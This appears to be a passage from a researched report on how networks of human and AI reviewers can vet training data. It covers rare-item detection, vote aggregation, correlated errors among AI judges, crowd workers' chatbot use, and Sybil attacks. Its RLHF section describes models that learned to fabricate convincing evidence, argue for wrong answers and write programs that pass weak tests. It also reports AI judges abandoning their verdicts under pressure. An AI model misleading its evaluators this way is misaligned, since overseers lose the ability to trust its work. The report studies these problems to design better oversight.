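The effect of vague guidelines is easier to see because some studies asked the same people both clear and unclear questions. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts classified 100 chatbot replies to users who had disagreed with the chatbot. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a reply contained an explicit apology (kappa 0.91), but much less on what the chatbot had done with its original claim, which required finer distinctions (kappa 0.54). *PairPref*'s annotators agreed 99.25 per cent of the time on whether a remembered preference applied to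 a situation, but picked exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62 per cent of situations.

Specific criteria can make even professional work easy to judge consistently. In *MKA* (2026), three specialists marked each criterion for a professional task as pass or fail. Pairs of specialists agreed 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for *GDPval*'s experts, who judged which piece of work was better overall. About 30 per cent of the specialists' marks were fails, so they were not just passing everything.

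How closely reviewers agree also depends on the form of the question. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared scoring items for beauty from 1 to 5 with choosing between two items. When scoring, some annotators gave a 1 or a 5 to 10 per cent of items and others to 81 per cent. Their rankings agreed more closely when they chose between two items.

A network can therefore improve agreement among reviewers by replacing "Is this answer good?" with a list of specific checks. But the results then depend more on whoever writes the list, as with the guidelines in the ibuprofen example.

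### Rare targets

Reviewers miss a larger share of bad items when bad items are rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect* and have found it in people who search X-rays for disease or luggage for weapons. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also affects data labelling.

They first reanalysed two experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. In one experiment, the experimenters told a group of students that 10 per cent of the pictures showed cancerous cells. These students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more.

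The students' caution was partly sensible. If a cell looks equally like both types and only one in ten is cancerous, "non-cancerous" is the better guess. A reviewer who guesses this way makes fewer mistakes overall, but misses items the review is meant to find. Bad items in training data may be much rarer than 10 per cent, so the miss rate there could be even higher.

Epping and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect among 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. One image in three was a gold question, for which users saw the right answer immediately after responding. Of the other images, 20 per cent showed cancerous cells. For half the users, 20 per cent of the gold questions also showed cancerous cells, and these users missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells in the other images. For the other half, 50 per cent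 of the gold questions showed cancerous cells, and these users missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

The balanced gold questions raised the share of cancerous cells among all the images a user saw from 20 to 30 per cent. In a dataset with 1 per cent bad items, the same mixture would raise the share of bad items to about 17 per cent. A third of the reviewing would go to items whose answers were already known, and the extra false alarms would add more work.

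Another remedy was to ask users for a probability instead of a yes or no. With unbalanced gold questions, nine users' combined yes-or-no answers missed 28 per cent of cancerous cells. When users gave probabilities, the researchers could use the gold questions to measure how far users underestimated the chance of cancer. Correcting for this in both the individual answers and the nine-person averages reduced the misses to about 9 per cent, with false alarms at about 3 per cent. This seems the more promising method for a review network, but it too can fail if an attacker's items are harder to spot than the gold questions.

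### Wrong answers that sound right

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. A chatbot can earn high ratings by being right or by seeming right, and training may encourage both. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on small models of the time.

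The researchers recruited 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, to judge answers to questions about long passages. For each question, they saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run tests on it. The evaluators judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. During training, an automatic score stood in for human approval.

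| Task and training score | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, score based on judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, score based on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, score based on two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

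Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' answers became barely more accurate. After training, the models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and challenged the explanation in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that the software cut the passages so short during training that 86 to 88 per cent of the reading questions became unanswerable. The scoring program did not receive the passages. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it has little to learn except persuasion. Wen's team told them that limited information was a deliberate part of the design.

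Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading experiments with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the scoring program. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead. Experiments in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offer some support for that concern. Similar training raised satisfaction ratings and made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements more common.

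The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it does not change the evaluators' measured results. They approved up to 70 per cent of the wrong answers even though they had the full passages. Three minutes was far too short to read a passage of several thousand words, so they had to rely heavily on the argument. Reviewers who earn a fixed fee per item are under similar pressure to work quickly, and much of the text they check now comes from chatbots.

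### How often crowd workers use AI

Reviewers who are paid for their own judgement might submit a chatbot's instead. Most of the evidence on this comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites that recruit people for small online tasks. Prolific caters mainly to researchers. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise a text.

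*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* repeated the exercise on Prolific a few weeks later. The researchers asked 161 workers to summarise scientific abstracts, and trained a program to detect summaries written by a chatbot. They estimated that 33 to 35 per cent of the summaries came from AI. In a second experiment, with 720 workers, AI use was 27.6 per cent without countermeasures. It fell to 15.9 per cent when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and showed them the abstract as an image, so they could not copy the text. Asking workers to use their own words had almost no effect.

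The most recent comparison, Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), found a much wider gap between the two sites. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about privacy and drones in the summer of 2025. They looked for people who copied questions and pasted in long answers, and asked participants whether they had used AI. On the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk.

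The fall on Prolific since 2023 may reflect a difference in tasks rather than a change in habits. Summarising an abstract is tedious and a chatbot does it well, while a survey about drones asks for opinions that people can give in a few words. The figure for Mechanical Turk may partly reflect organised activity, since 40.8 per cent of participants there had closely related internet addresses. A separate analysis, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, found little sign of chatbots completing whole surveys, except on Mechanical Turk, where the share was 16 per cent. That test was narrower than Xu and Malkin's, because most of the people they flagged had pasted in answers themselves.

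Countermeasures against AI use did not reliably produce better data. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5 per cent still used AI. They also found that 29.4 per cent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy, though some of these people may also have used AI. In the 2023 experiment on Prolific, workers who were told not to use AI kept fewer of the essential keywords in their summaries.

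Asking people afterwards whether they used AI is also unreliable. None of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants reported using it, although several had been caught pasting. The suspected AI users in this survey were, if anything, slower than the rest, even though many researchers treat very fast answers as a warning sign.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) asked 155 researchers how they deal with crowd workers who use AI to write their answers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Most of the 44 had expected this, but ten had taken no precautions, half of them because they did not know what to do. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data and treated them like any others. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

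All these studies concern written answers, but a reviewer may only click "accept" or "reject", which leaves no prose to analyse. A network would then have to rely on records of behaviour, gold questions or payment rules that make copying unprofitable. Xu and Malkin also tested AI agents that operate a web browser by themselves. Google's Gemini refused to complete the survey in all 90 attempts. Anthropic's Claude could fill it in without triggering the restrictions on pasting, but refused in all 30 attempts when the survey asked for human answers. Perplexity's agent completed that version in seven of 30 attempts. These refusals offer some protection for now, but a network could not count on them because a cheat can choose an agent that refuses less often.

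### Better answers that are all alike

An AI-assisted answer is often better than what the worker would have written alone. In the summarising experiments, summaries that the program classed as AI-written kept 40.1 per cent of the essential keywords, compared with 31.2 per cent for human ones. But the AI-written summaries were also more alike, scoring 45.6 per cent on a measure of uniformity, compared with 27.1 per cent for the human ones.

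Xu and Malkin found the same pattern. Suspected AI answers about drones typically covered four themes, while human answers covered one, yet the AI answers were more alike. Their average similarity was 0.535, on a scale where identical texts score 1, compared with 0.347 for human answers. They also misrepresented what people wanted, as only 11 per cent asked drone operators to delete the data, against nearly 30 per cent of human answers. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants chose a scientist.

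This happens because a language model tends to produce the most likely answer to a question, so people who ask it the same question get variations on one answer. People answering for themselves draw on different memories, interests and mistakes. The most likely answer may be enough for a summary, but a review network depends on differences between its reviewers. Suppose reviewers catch 70 per cent of bad items unaided, and a popular chatbot catches 80 per cent. A reviewer who copies the chatbot improves by ten percentage points. If all her colleagues copy it too, everyone misses the same 20 per cent, and adding reviewers no longer helps. An attacker could also test items on the chatbot beforehand, just as they could with an automated filter.

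### Pairing reviewers with AI openly

Since a ban on AI is hard to enforce, a network may do better to provide AI assistance and record how reviewers use it. Velutharambath and colleagues found that about half of the 120 researchers who answered the question considered AI acceptable for some purposes, such as polishing language or factual work, while about 12 per cent said it was never acceptable. A few approved of having people verify AI drafts, which is close to what a reviewer does.

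Huang's specialists showed the largest measured gain in accuracy. They first labelled the claims unaided. An AI system then checked the same claims and, wherever it disagreed with the existing label, proposed a new one with evidence. The specialists decided which case was stronger. Over four rounds, with increasingly capable systems, their accuracy on the gold questions rose from 60.8 to 90.9 per cent. Part of the gain may come from looking at the same claims again.

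AI is also approaching the consistency of human experts on some tasks. *MKA*'s automatic grader agreed with specialists on 96.2 per cent of the specific criteria. Some of its mistakes were easy for a person to correct, such as failing an answer because it was worded differently from the expected one. *GDPval*'s grader, which compared whole pieces of work, agreed with experts 66 per cent of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another.

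Reviewers may defer to the assistant when it is wrong. Wen's reading experiment suggests how bad this can be, because the evaluators were in effect working with an assistant that recommended an answer and argued for it. In the worst case, they chose wrongly between two options 58.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

AI assistants can also defer to reviewers. Wu tested 13 language models as judges of chatbot answers, then pressed them to change their judgements. The median model gave in 91.4 per cent of the time. An assistant that gives in so readily would not stop a reviewer from making a mistake, and its agreement would make her more confident in the mistake.

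A network could limit both problems by having each reviewer commit to a verdict before seeing the assistant's. The assistant would then present evidence, and the network would record whether the reviewer changed her mind. Gold questions on which the assistant is known to be wrong would measure how often reviewers accept its mistakes. If panel members used assistants built on different models, shared mistakes would be less likely, though models from different companies may still make some of the same ones. These steps add time to each item, so they probably suit specialist work and disputed items better than routine checks.

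## Combining several reviewers' judgements

Individual reviewers often miss bad items, so a network usually shows each item to several reviewers and combines their votes. How much this helps depends on the *aggregation* rule, which turns the votes into one verdict, and on whether the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

### Majority vote and the jury theorem

Suppose five reviewers judge an item independently, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are. There are ten ways to pick the three who are right and five ways to pick the four, so the probability is

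10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The panel is therefore right 83.7 per cent of the time. A panel of nine such reviewers would be right 90.1 per cent of the time, and a panel of fifteen 95 per cent.

The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result, now known as his *jury theorem*, in 1785. As an odd-sized panel grows, the chance that its majority is right rises towards certainty, on the following assumptions:

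- There are two possible verdicts, and one of them is correct whatever the panel decides.
- Every reviewer is right with the same probability, which is above one half.
- One reviewer's success or failure on an item says nothing about another's.

If the probability is below one half, the theorem works in reverse and larger panels do worse.

The second assumption can fail even when reviewers are right on most items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that in a criminal trial, each judge may need to be right more than half the time about the guilty and also about the innocent. In a data review, this means that sensitivity and specificity must both exceed 0.5. If reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.95, and 1 per cent of items are bad, each reviewer judges 94 per cent of items correctly. Yet a majority vote of five flags only 32 per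 cent of the bad items, compared with 40 per cent for a single reviewer. This probably explains why majority votes of seven students missed more cancerous cells than the average student did in the experiments that Epping and colleagues reanalysed.

A network can avoid the problem by requiring fewer flags to reject an item. If two flags out of five are enough, the same panel catches 66 per cent of bad items and wrongly rejects 2.3 per cent of good ones. A single reviewer catches 40 per cent and wrongly rejects 5 per cent, so the two-flag rule is better on both measures.

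### Giving skilled reviewers more weight

Equal votes can waste skill. Suppose one reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent. The majority is right if the best reviewer is right and at least one colleague agrees, or if she is wrong and both colleagues are right:

0.9(1 − 0.4²) + 0.1(0.6²) = 0.792

The panel is right 79.2 per cent of the time, so the network would do better to ignore the two weaker reviewers.

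The best weights follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose an item is equally likely to be good or bad, and reviewer *i* is right with probability *pᵢ* on both kinds. If she votes "bad", that vote is *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*) times as likely for a bad item as for a good one, so it multiplies the odds that the item is bad by this ratio. A vote of "good" divides the odds by the same ratio. When errors are independent, the network can apply each vote in turn. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each reviewer adds or subtracts a fixed weight:

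*wᵢ* = ln(*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*))

The network rejects the item if the total is positive. No other rule is right more often. *Ranking of weighted majority rules* credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982).

A reviewer with 90 per cent accuracy has a weight of 2.20, and one with 60 per cent accuracy has a weight of 0.41. Two 60 per cent reviewers together have a weight of 0.81, so they can never outvote the 90 per cent reviewer, and the panel of three is right 90 per cent of the time. *Are two better than one* states that a simple majority of three people beats the best member if any two weights add up to more than the third. The joint vote of two equally skilled reviewers should therefore overrule a 90 per cent reviewer only if each of the two is right more than 75 per cent of the time.

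Weak reviewers can still help a larger panel. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the example of a panel with two members who are 90 per cent accurate and three who are 60 per cent accurate. A simple majority vote is right 87.7 per cent of the time, while a vote with the best weights is right 92.7 per cent of the time. With the best weights, the two strong members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three breaks the tie when they disagree.

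Bad items are usually much rarer than good ones, and reviewers differ in how often they miss bad items and raise false alarms. Bayes' rule accounts for both. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is bad by *s*/(1 − *c*), where *s* is the reviewer's sensitivity and *c* is their specificity, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/*c*. For *s* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.95, these factors are 14 and 0.32. If 1 per cent of items are bad, the odds start at 1 to 99. One flag raises the probability that the item is bad to 12 per cent, and a second raises it to 66 per cent. The network must then choose the probability at which to reject an item, based on how much worse it considers a missed bad item than a false alarm.

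These weights require good estimates of each reviewer's accuracy. If a reviewer answers 45 of 50 gold questions correctly, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 98 per cent, and her weight anywhere from about 1.5 to 4.1. If she answers all 50 correctly, her weight becomes infinite and she overrules everyone else, so it would be sensible to cap the weights.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

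Gold questions are expensive, and an attacker may learn to recognise them. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate reviewers' accuracy and the correct verdicts together, from the votes alone. Their full model gives each reviewer a separate error rate for each kind of item. The example below uses a simpler version, which gives each reviewer one accuracy figure and treats good and bad items as equally common. Reviewers A, B and C have voted on six items.

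| Item | A | B | C | Majority | Probability of being bad after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | bad | bad | bad | 95% |
| 2 | bad | bad | good | bad | 83% |
| 3 | good | good | bad | good | 17% |
| 4 | bad | good | bad | bad | 83% |
| 5 | good | bad | good | good | 17% |
| 6 | bad | good | good | good | 56% |

The algorithm first treats the majority verdicts as correct. Reviewer A agrees with five of the six, so her estimated accuracy is 5/6, or odds of 5 to 1. Reviewers B and C each agree with four, so their estimated accuracy is 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1.

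It then uses these odds to judge each item again. On item 6, A's vote multiplies the odds that the item is bad by 5, while the votes of B and C each divide them by 2. The odds become 5/4, a 56 per cent probability that the item is bad. The verdict changes from good to bad, although two of the three reviewers voted "good".

The next round estimates the reviewers' accuracy from these new probabilities. A gets credit for 0.95 of a correct answer on item 1, for example, and 0.56 on item 6. Her estimated accuracy falls slightly to 81 per cent, but B's and C's fall to 57 per cent, so the probability that item 6 is bad rises to 71 per cent. The algorithm repeats both steps until the figures stop changing noticeably. Six items are far too few to judge accuracy reliably, because A may have been lucky.

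This procedure is an example of *expectation-maximisation*, or EM. Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable under the model as the round before, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is not the best one. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these methods, sets out when the votes contain enough information to recover the truth. At least three reviewers must judge many of the same items, their votes must depend on whether the item is good or bad, and their errors must be independent once the true label is fixed. They must also be right more often than wrong. Without that last condition, the model would fit the votes equally well if every verdict were reversed and every accuracy of 80 per cent became 20 per cent.

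The independence condition is the most dangerous one to violate, because the algorithm can judge reviewers only by how much they agree. Suppose four reviewers check 100 medical rankings, and a faulty guideline leads three of them to the same wrong verdict on 30. They get the other 70 right, while the fourth reviewer, a pharmacist, gets all 100 right. The algorithm would rate the three at 100 per cent and the pharmacist at 70 per cent, and would then give her objections less weight. Checking more items under the same guideline would make the algorithm more confident in these ratings. Gold questions can expose the error, but only if whoever wrote their answers did not follow that guideline.

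The best method also depends on the number of votes per item. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, compared majority voting with Dawid-Skene on questions about whether one sentence implies another. With two votes per item, majority voting was right on 76.9 per cent of items and Dawid-Skene on 75.7 per cent. With five votes, Dawid-Skene led by 89.9 to 84.5 per cent. They also found that the people who answer the most questions have the most influence on the result. In two of their four datasets, the busiest workers tended to be less accurate, and some had answered many yes-or-no questions no better than chance. A network that pays per item could easily attract such people. Giving less weight to frequent workers' votes raised Dawid-Skene's accuracy with two votes per item to as much as 79.8 per cent, but it can reduce accuracy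 when the busiest workers are also the best.

### Spectral methods and their guarantees

EM may need a good starting point, and *spectral* methods can find one from how often reviewers agree. Suppose A and B make independent errors and are right with probabilities *p*(A) and *p*(B). They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

½ + 2(*p*(A) − ½)(*p*(B) − ½)

If they agree on 74 per cent of items, the product of the two brackets is 0.12. This is not enough to tell them apart, because their accuracies could be 90 and 80 per cent, or both could be about 85. A third reviewer settles the matter. If A and C agree 66 per cent of the time and B and C 62 per cent, the other products are 0.08 and 0.06. A's accuracy is then

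½ + √(0.12 × 0.08 / 0.06) = 0.9

The same calculation gives 80 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C. The negative square root would give 10 per cent for A, so the method has to assume that reviewers are mostly right. For larger panels, spectral methods combine many agreement rates at once by using the eigenvectors of a matrix, which are a standard tool for finding the main pattern in a large table of numbers.

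Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, use a spectral estimate to start the Dawid-Skene algorithm. They prove that, with enough reviewers and items, this method labels every item correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, however small δ is. The numbers of reviewers and items required grow with the logarithm of 1/δ. Two earlier spectral methods needed numbers that grow with 1/δ², so making δ ten times smaller took about a hundred times as many reviewers and items.

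Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can succeed with too few informative reviewers. For example, if 12 reviewers judge every item and are each right 55 per cent of the time, any method will get a fixed share of items wrong in the worst case. The bound on the error in reviewers' estimated accuracy is fairly loose. For 100 reviewers who all read the same 10,000 items, it puts each estimate within about 11 percentage points of the reviewer's true accuracy, with 95 per cent confidence, if the theorem's other conditions hold. Actual estimates may be much closer.

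They tested the methods on five collections of labels from crowd workers. The figures are the percentages of items that each method labelled wrongly.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene, starting from majority vote | Dawid-Skene, starting from spectral estimate | An earlier spectral method alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 24.1 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 27.8 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 49.1 |
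| Document quality | 34.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 43.0 |
| Dog breeds | 19.6 | 16.7 | 16.9 | two labels only |
| Relevance of search results | 26.9 | 15.7 | 15.9 | two labels only |

Dawid-Skene beat majority voting on every task, but starting it from a spectral estimate made little difference. The earlier spectral method, which also had a mathematical guarantee, did worse than majority voting on all three tasks it could handle. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the real data did not meet its assumptions. Their own guarantee also requires errors to be independent.

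### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Secret voting stops reviewers from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent. Reviewers may have read the same guidelines, attended the same training or consulted the same chatbot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes, and notes that they usually make people right or wrong together. Deliberate collusion has a similar effect but needs different defences.

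The cost of shared errors can be expressed as an effective number of reviewers. Suppose each of *n* reviewers' errors has variance *v*, and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then

*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent reviewers has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

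*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Panel size | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Upper limit, 1/*r* | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

When the correlation between reviewers is 0.2, a panel of any size is worth no more than five independent reviewers. Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than a hundred with a correlation of 0.4. Once a network has a handful of reviewers per item, it gains more by recruiting people with different training and employers than by recruiting more people with similar backgrounds.

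The formula gives the variance of the average vote, which does not by itself determine how often the majority is right. Suppose every reviewer misjudges the same 10 per cent of items, and reviewers make independent errors on the rest. Then even a very large panel can be right at most 90 per cent of the time. A reviewer who is right on 70 per cent of all items must be right on 78 per cent of the items that are not misjudged by everyone. The majority of five such reviewers is right 83.1 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 83.7 per cent for fully independent reviewers, but fifteen reach only 89.2 per cent instead of 95, so a pilot with small panels could easily miss the problem.

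The correlation between two reviewers' errors in this example is about 0.26, so the formula gives any panel, however large, an effective number of fewer than four independent reviewers. Yet a very large panel is right nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as nine independent reviewers would be. The effective number is useful for comparing panels, but a network still needs gold questions to measure a panel's accuracy.

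### Measured correlations

The best measurements of how often reviewers make the same mistakes come from AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer most often chosen by 100 people counted as correct. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

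The panel of nine models, used as judges, was right on 72.0 per cent of items by majority vote, and its best single member on 71.8 per cent. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than majority voting, at 70.7 per cent, as one would expect when the judges' agreement partly reflects shared mistakes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation among the judges to 0.46.

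*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so more accurate AI reviewers may be less independent of one another.

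Choosing models from different developers seems to help by varying amounts. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of models and instructions as judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but it still outperformed each individual judge. In Kohli's main experiment, the average difference between same-family and different-family pairs was only about 0.05, and the most similar pair came from different companies, Anthropic and Google.

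Different kinds of AI system can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a system that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The language models repeated 96 per cent of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the errors were independent. Some of these may not have been errors. On most of the panels with graded ratings, the AI judges gave lower scores than the human raters, which could reflect different unwritten conventions.

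There is much less evidence about people. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This suggests that people are more independent than AI judges, but the estimate probably overstates their independence. Kohli drew ten labels at random from each item's 100 votes without tracking who had cast them, so the estimate misses any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. Kohli also took the majority of those 100 votes as the correct answer, so any mistake that most people made was treated as correct. The correlation could be much higher in a network whose reviewers share guidelines and training.

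If a network knows which reviewers tend to err together, it can combine their votes into one. Suppose three of five reviewers copy a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time, and the other two are independently right 70 per cent of the time. In an ordinary majority vote, the chatbot's answer always wins, so the panel is right 80 per cent of the time. If the three copied votes count as one, accuracy rises to 82.6 per cent. Shapley and Grofman recommend this approach when correlations between groups are small. Ibrahim and colleagues describe algorithms that find the groups from patterns in the votes, and these beat ordinary methods in simulations. However, two reviewers may vote alike because both are good at the job, so records of their training, employers and software would help to identify the real groups.

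### When disagreement is not error

All these rules assume that every item has a correct verdict. That is true of factual questions, such as whether ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, but whether an answer contains too many warnings may depend on the reader's values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a shared standard can supply a correct answer to such a question, provided the standard exists before the vote. A network's guidelines could be that standard, but the verdict would then show only whether an item followed them. Other disputes come from ambiguous questions. "Which answer is better?" could mean which is more accurate or which a person would rather receive.

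Majority labels make minority preferences look rarer than they are. Suppose 20 per cent of people consistently prefer answers without warnings, and a network draws panels of five at random. That preference wins a majority on only 5.8 per cent of panels, and on even fewer if the panels are larger. A model trained on the resulting labels would learn that almost everyone wants warnings. Dawid-Skene could reinforce the effect, because it would treat the minority's consistent votes as mistakes and give those reviewers less weight on other items too.

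Reviewers often disagree, even on questions that sound factual. Kohli's 1,000 items included equal numbers with low, medium and high levels of human disagreement. Only 179 of them drew the same judgement from at least 80 per cent of the 100 people. Rao and Callison-Burch used a set of essays by language learners in which the average human rating fell exactly halfway between two levels for 46.8 per cent of the labels. They rounded these up, so rounding down would have changed nearly half the labels. They also report results separately for items on which all raters agreed and items on which raters were split.

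One remedy is to keep the votes and train on their distribution. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer B. A majority label tells the model that B is better and rewards it for predicting this with complete confidence. If the developer instead uses the label 0.6, the usual training penalty for a prediction *q* is

−[0.6 ln *q* + 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)]

This is smallest when *q* is 0.6, so the model learns to predict the split. Another approach predicts each person's ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch cite LLM-Rubric, a method that adjusts an AI judge's answer probabilities to match each person's labels. This can preserve differences between people that an average would hide, but it requires many ratings from each person and a record of who gave each one.

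Keeping the distribution of votes is of limited use when panels are small. If an item has a clear correct answer and five independent reviewers are each right 70 per cent of the time, they will split three to two on 44 per cent of such items through error alone. A three-to-two split is therefore weak evidence of a difference in values. With 100 votes, the margin of error around a 60 per cent share is about 10 percentage points. Few networks could afford that many votes on every item, but they could use large panels for a random sample. AI judges would be poor at identifying which items need large panels, since disagreement among Kohli's nine models correlated only weakly (0.30) with human disagreement.

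A network can also test whether a disagreement is about facts by showing reviewers evidence and asking them to vote again. Huang's specialists became much more accurate when they received evidence, so a factual dispute should often shrink. If a split remains and follows lines such as country, religion or profession, it is more likely to reflect values. The network could then publish each group's votes separately, or require support from more than one group. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network X, uses a related rule based on agreement among people who usually disagree. Both approaches depend on who votes, because the votes cannot show the views of people the network never recruited.

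## False identities and collusion among reviewers

The voting rules in the previous section treat every account as a separate person, but an open network, which lets strangers join over the internet, cannot easily check this. One actor can therefore pose as many independent reviewers, which is called a *Sybil attack*. If the network has 1,000 honest reviewers, an attacker who registers 250 accounts controls 20 per cent of the pool, and one who registers 1,001 controls a majority. Allowing only one vote per account does not prevent this, because the attacker can open more accounts.

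*Collusion* means that reviewers coordinate their votes instead of judging independently. Colluders may be real people with genuine documents, so identity checks will not expose them. The network has to limit their influence through how it assigns items and counts votes.

### Why strangers cannot prove they are different people

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can always pose as several, except under conditions he considered unrealistic. In his model, participants know one another only through messages. Two strangers can then prove they are distinct only by doing something one of them could not do alone.

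Douceur was writing about computers that solve puzzles or store large files, but much of his argument also applies to people. Suppose a network admits anyone who passes a one-hour test. One person could take the test repeatedly under different names unless the network tested everybody at the same time. Even then, an attacker who paid nine helpers to take it would get ten accounts. In general, an attacker with ten times the resources of the poorest member can obtain at least ten identities.

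Members could instead vouch for newcomers, but if five must vouch for each one, an attacker with five accounts can use them to admit any number of false ones. Honest members can also be fooled if they test newcomers at different times, because an attacker could show a different identity to each group of five. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker could obtain 200 identities this way.

False identities reduce the number of attackers a network can withstand. If its voting rule tolerates 20 per cent bad accounts and each attacker can run ten accounts, the network can withstand attackers making up only about 2 per cent of participants.

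About half the papers covered by *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* either recommended certification by a trusted body or described the problem without solving it. According to the survey, only certification could eliminate the attack completely, and it requires a central authority to give each participant exactly one identity. A decentralised network must therefore either accept such an authority or tolerate some false accounts and limit the harm they do.

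### What identity checks cost

Each of the usual checks makes a second account more expensive, but each also excludes some honest people and collects information that could leak.

| Check | What an attacker needs for another account | Whom it may exclude | What it may leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | A stolen document or a willing owner | People without papers, or who need anonymity | Names, addresses, document scans |
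| Proof of personhood | Another living person who will enrol | People who live far from an enrolment site or refuse a scan | Biometric data |
| Professional credentials | A qualified accomplice or a stolen licence | Skilled people without formal qualifications | Profession and employer |
| Invitation and reputation | A sponsor and a record of good work | People who know no members | Personal contacts and voting history |
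| Deposit | Money, which the attacker gets back if not caught | People who cannot spare the money | Payment details |

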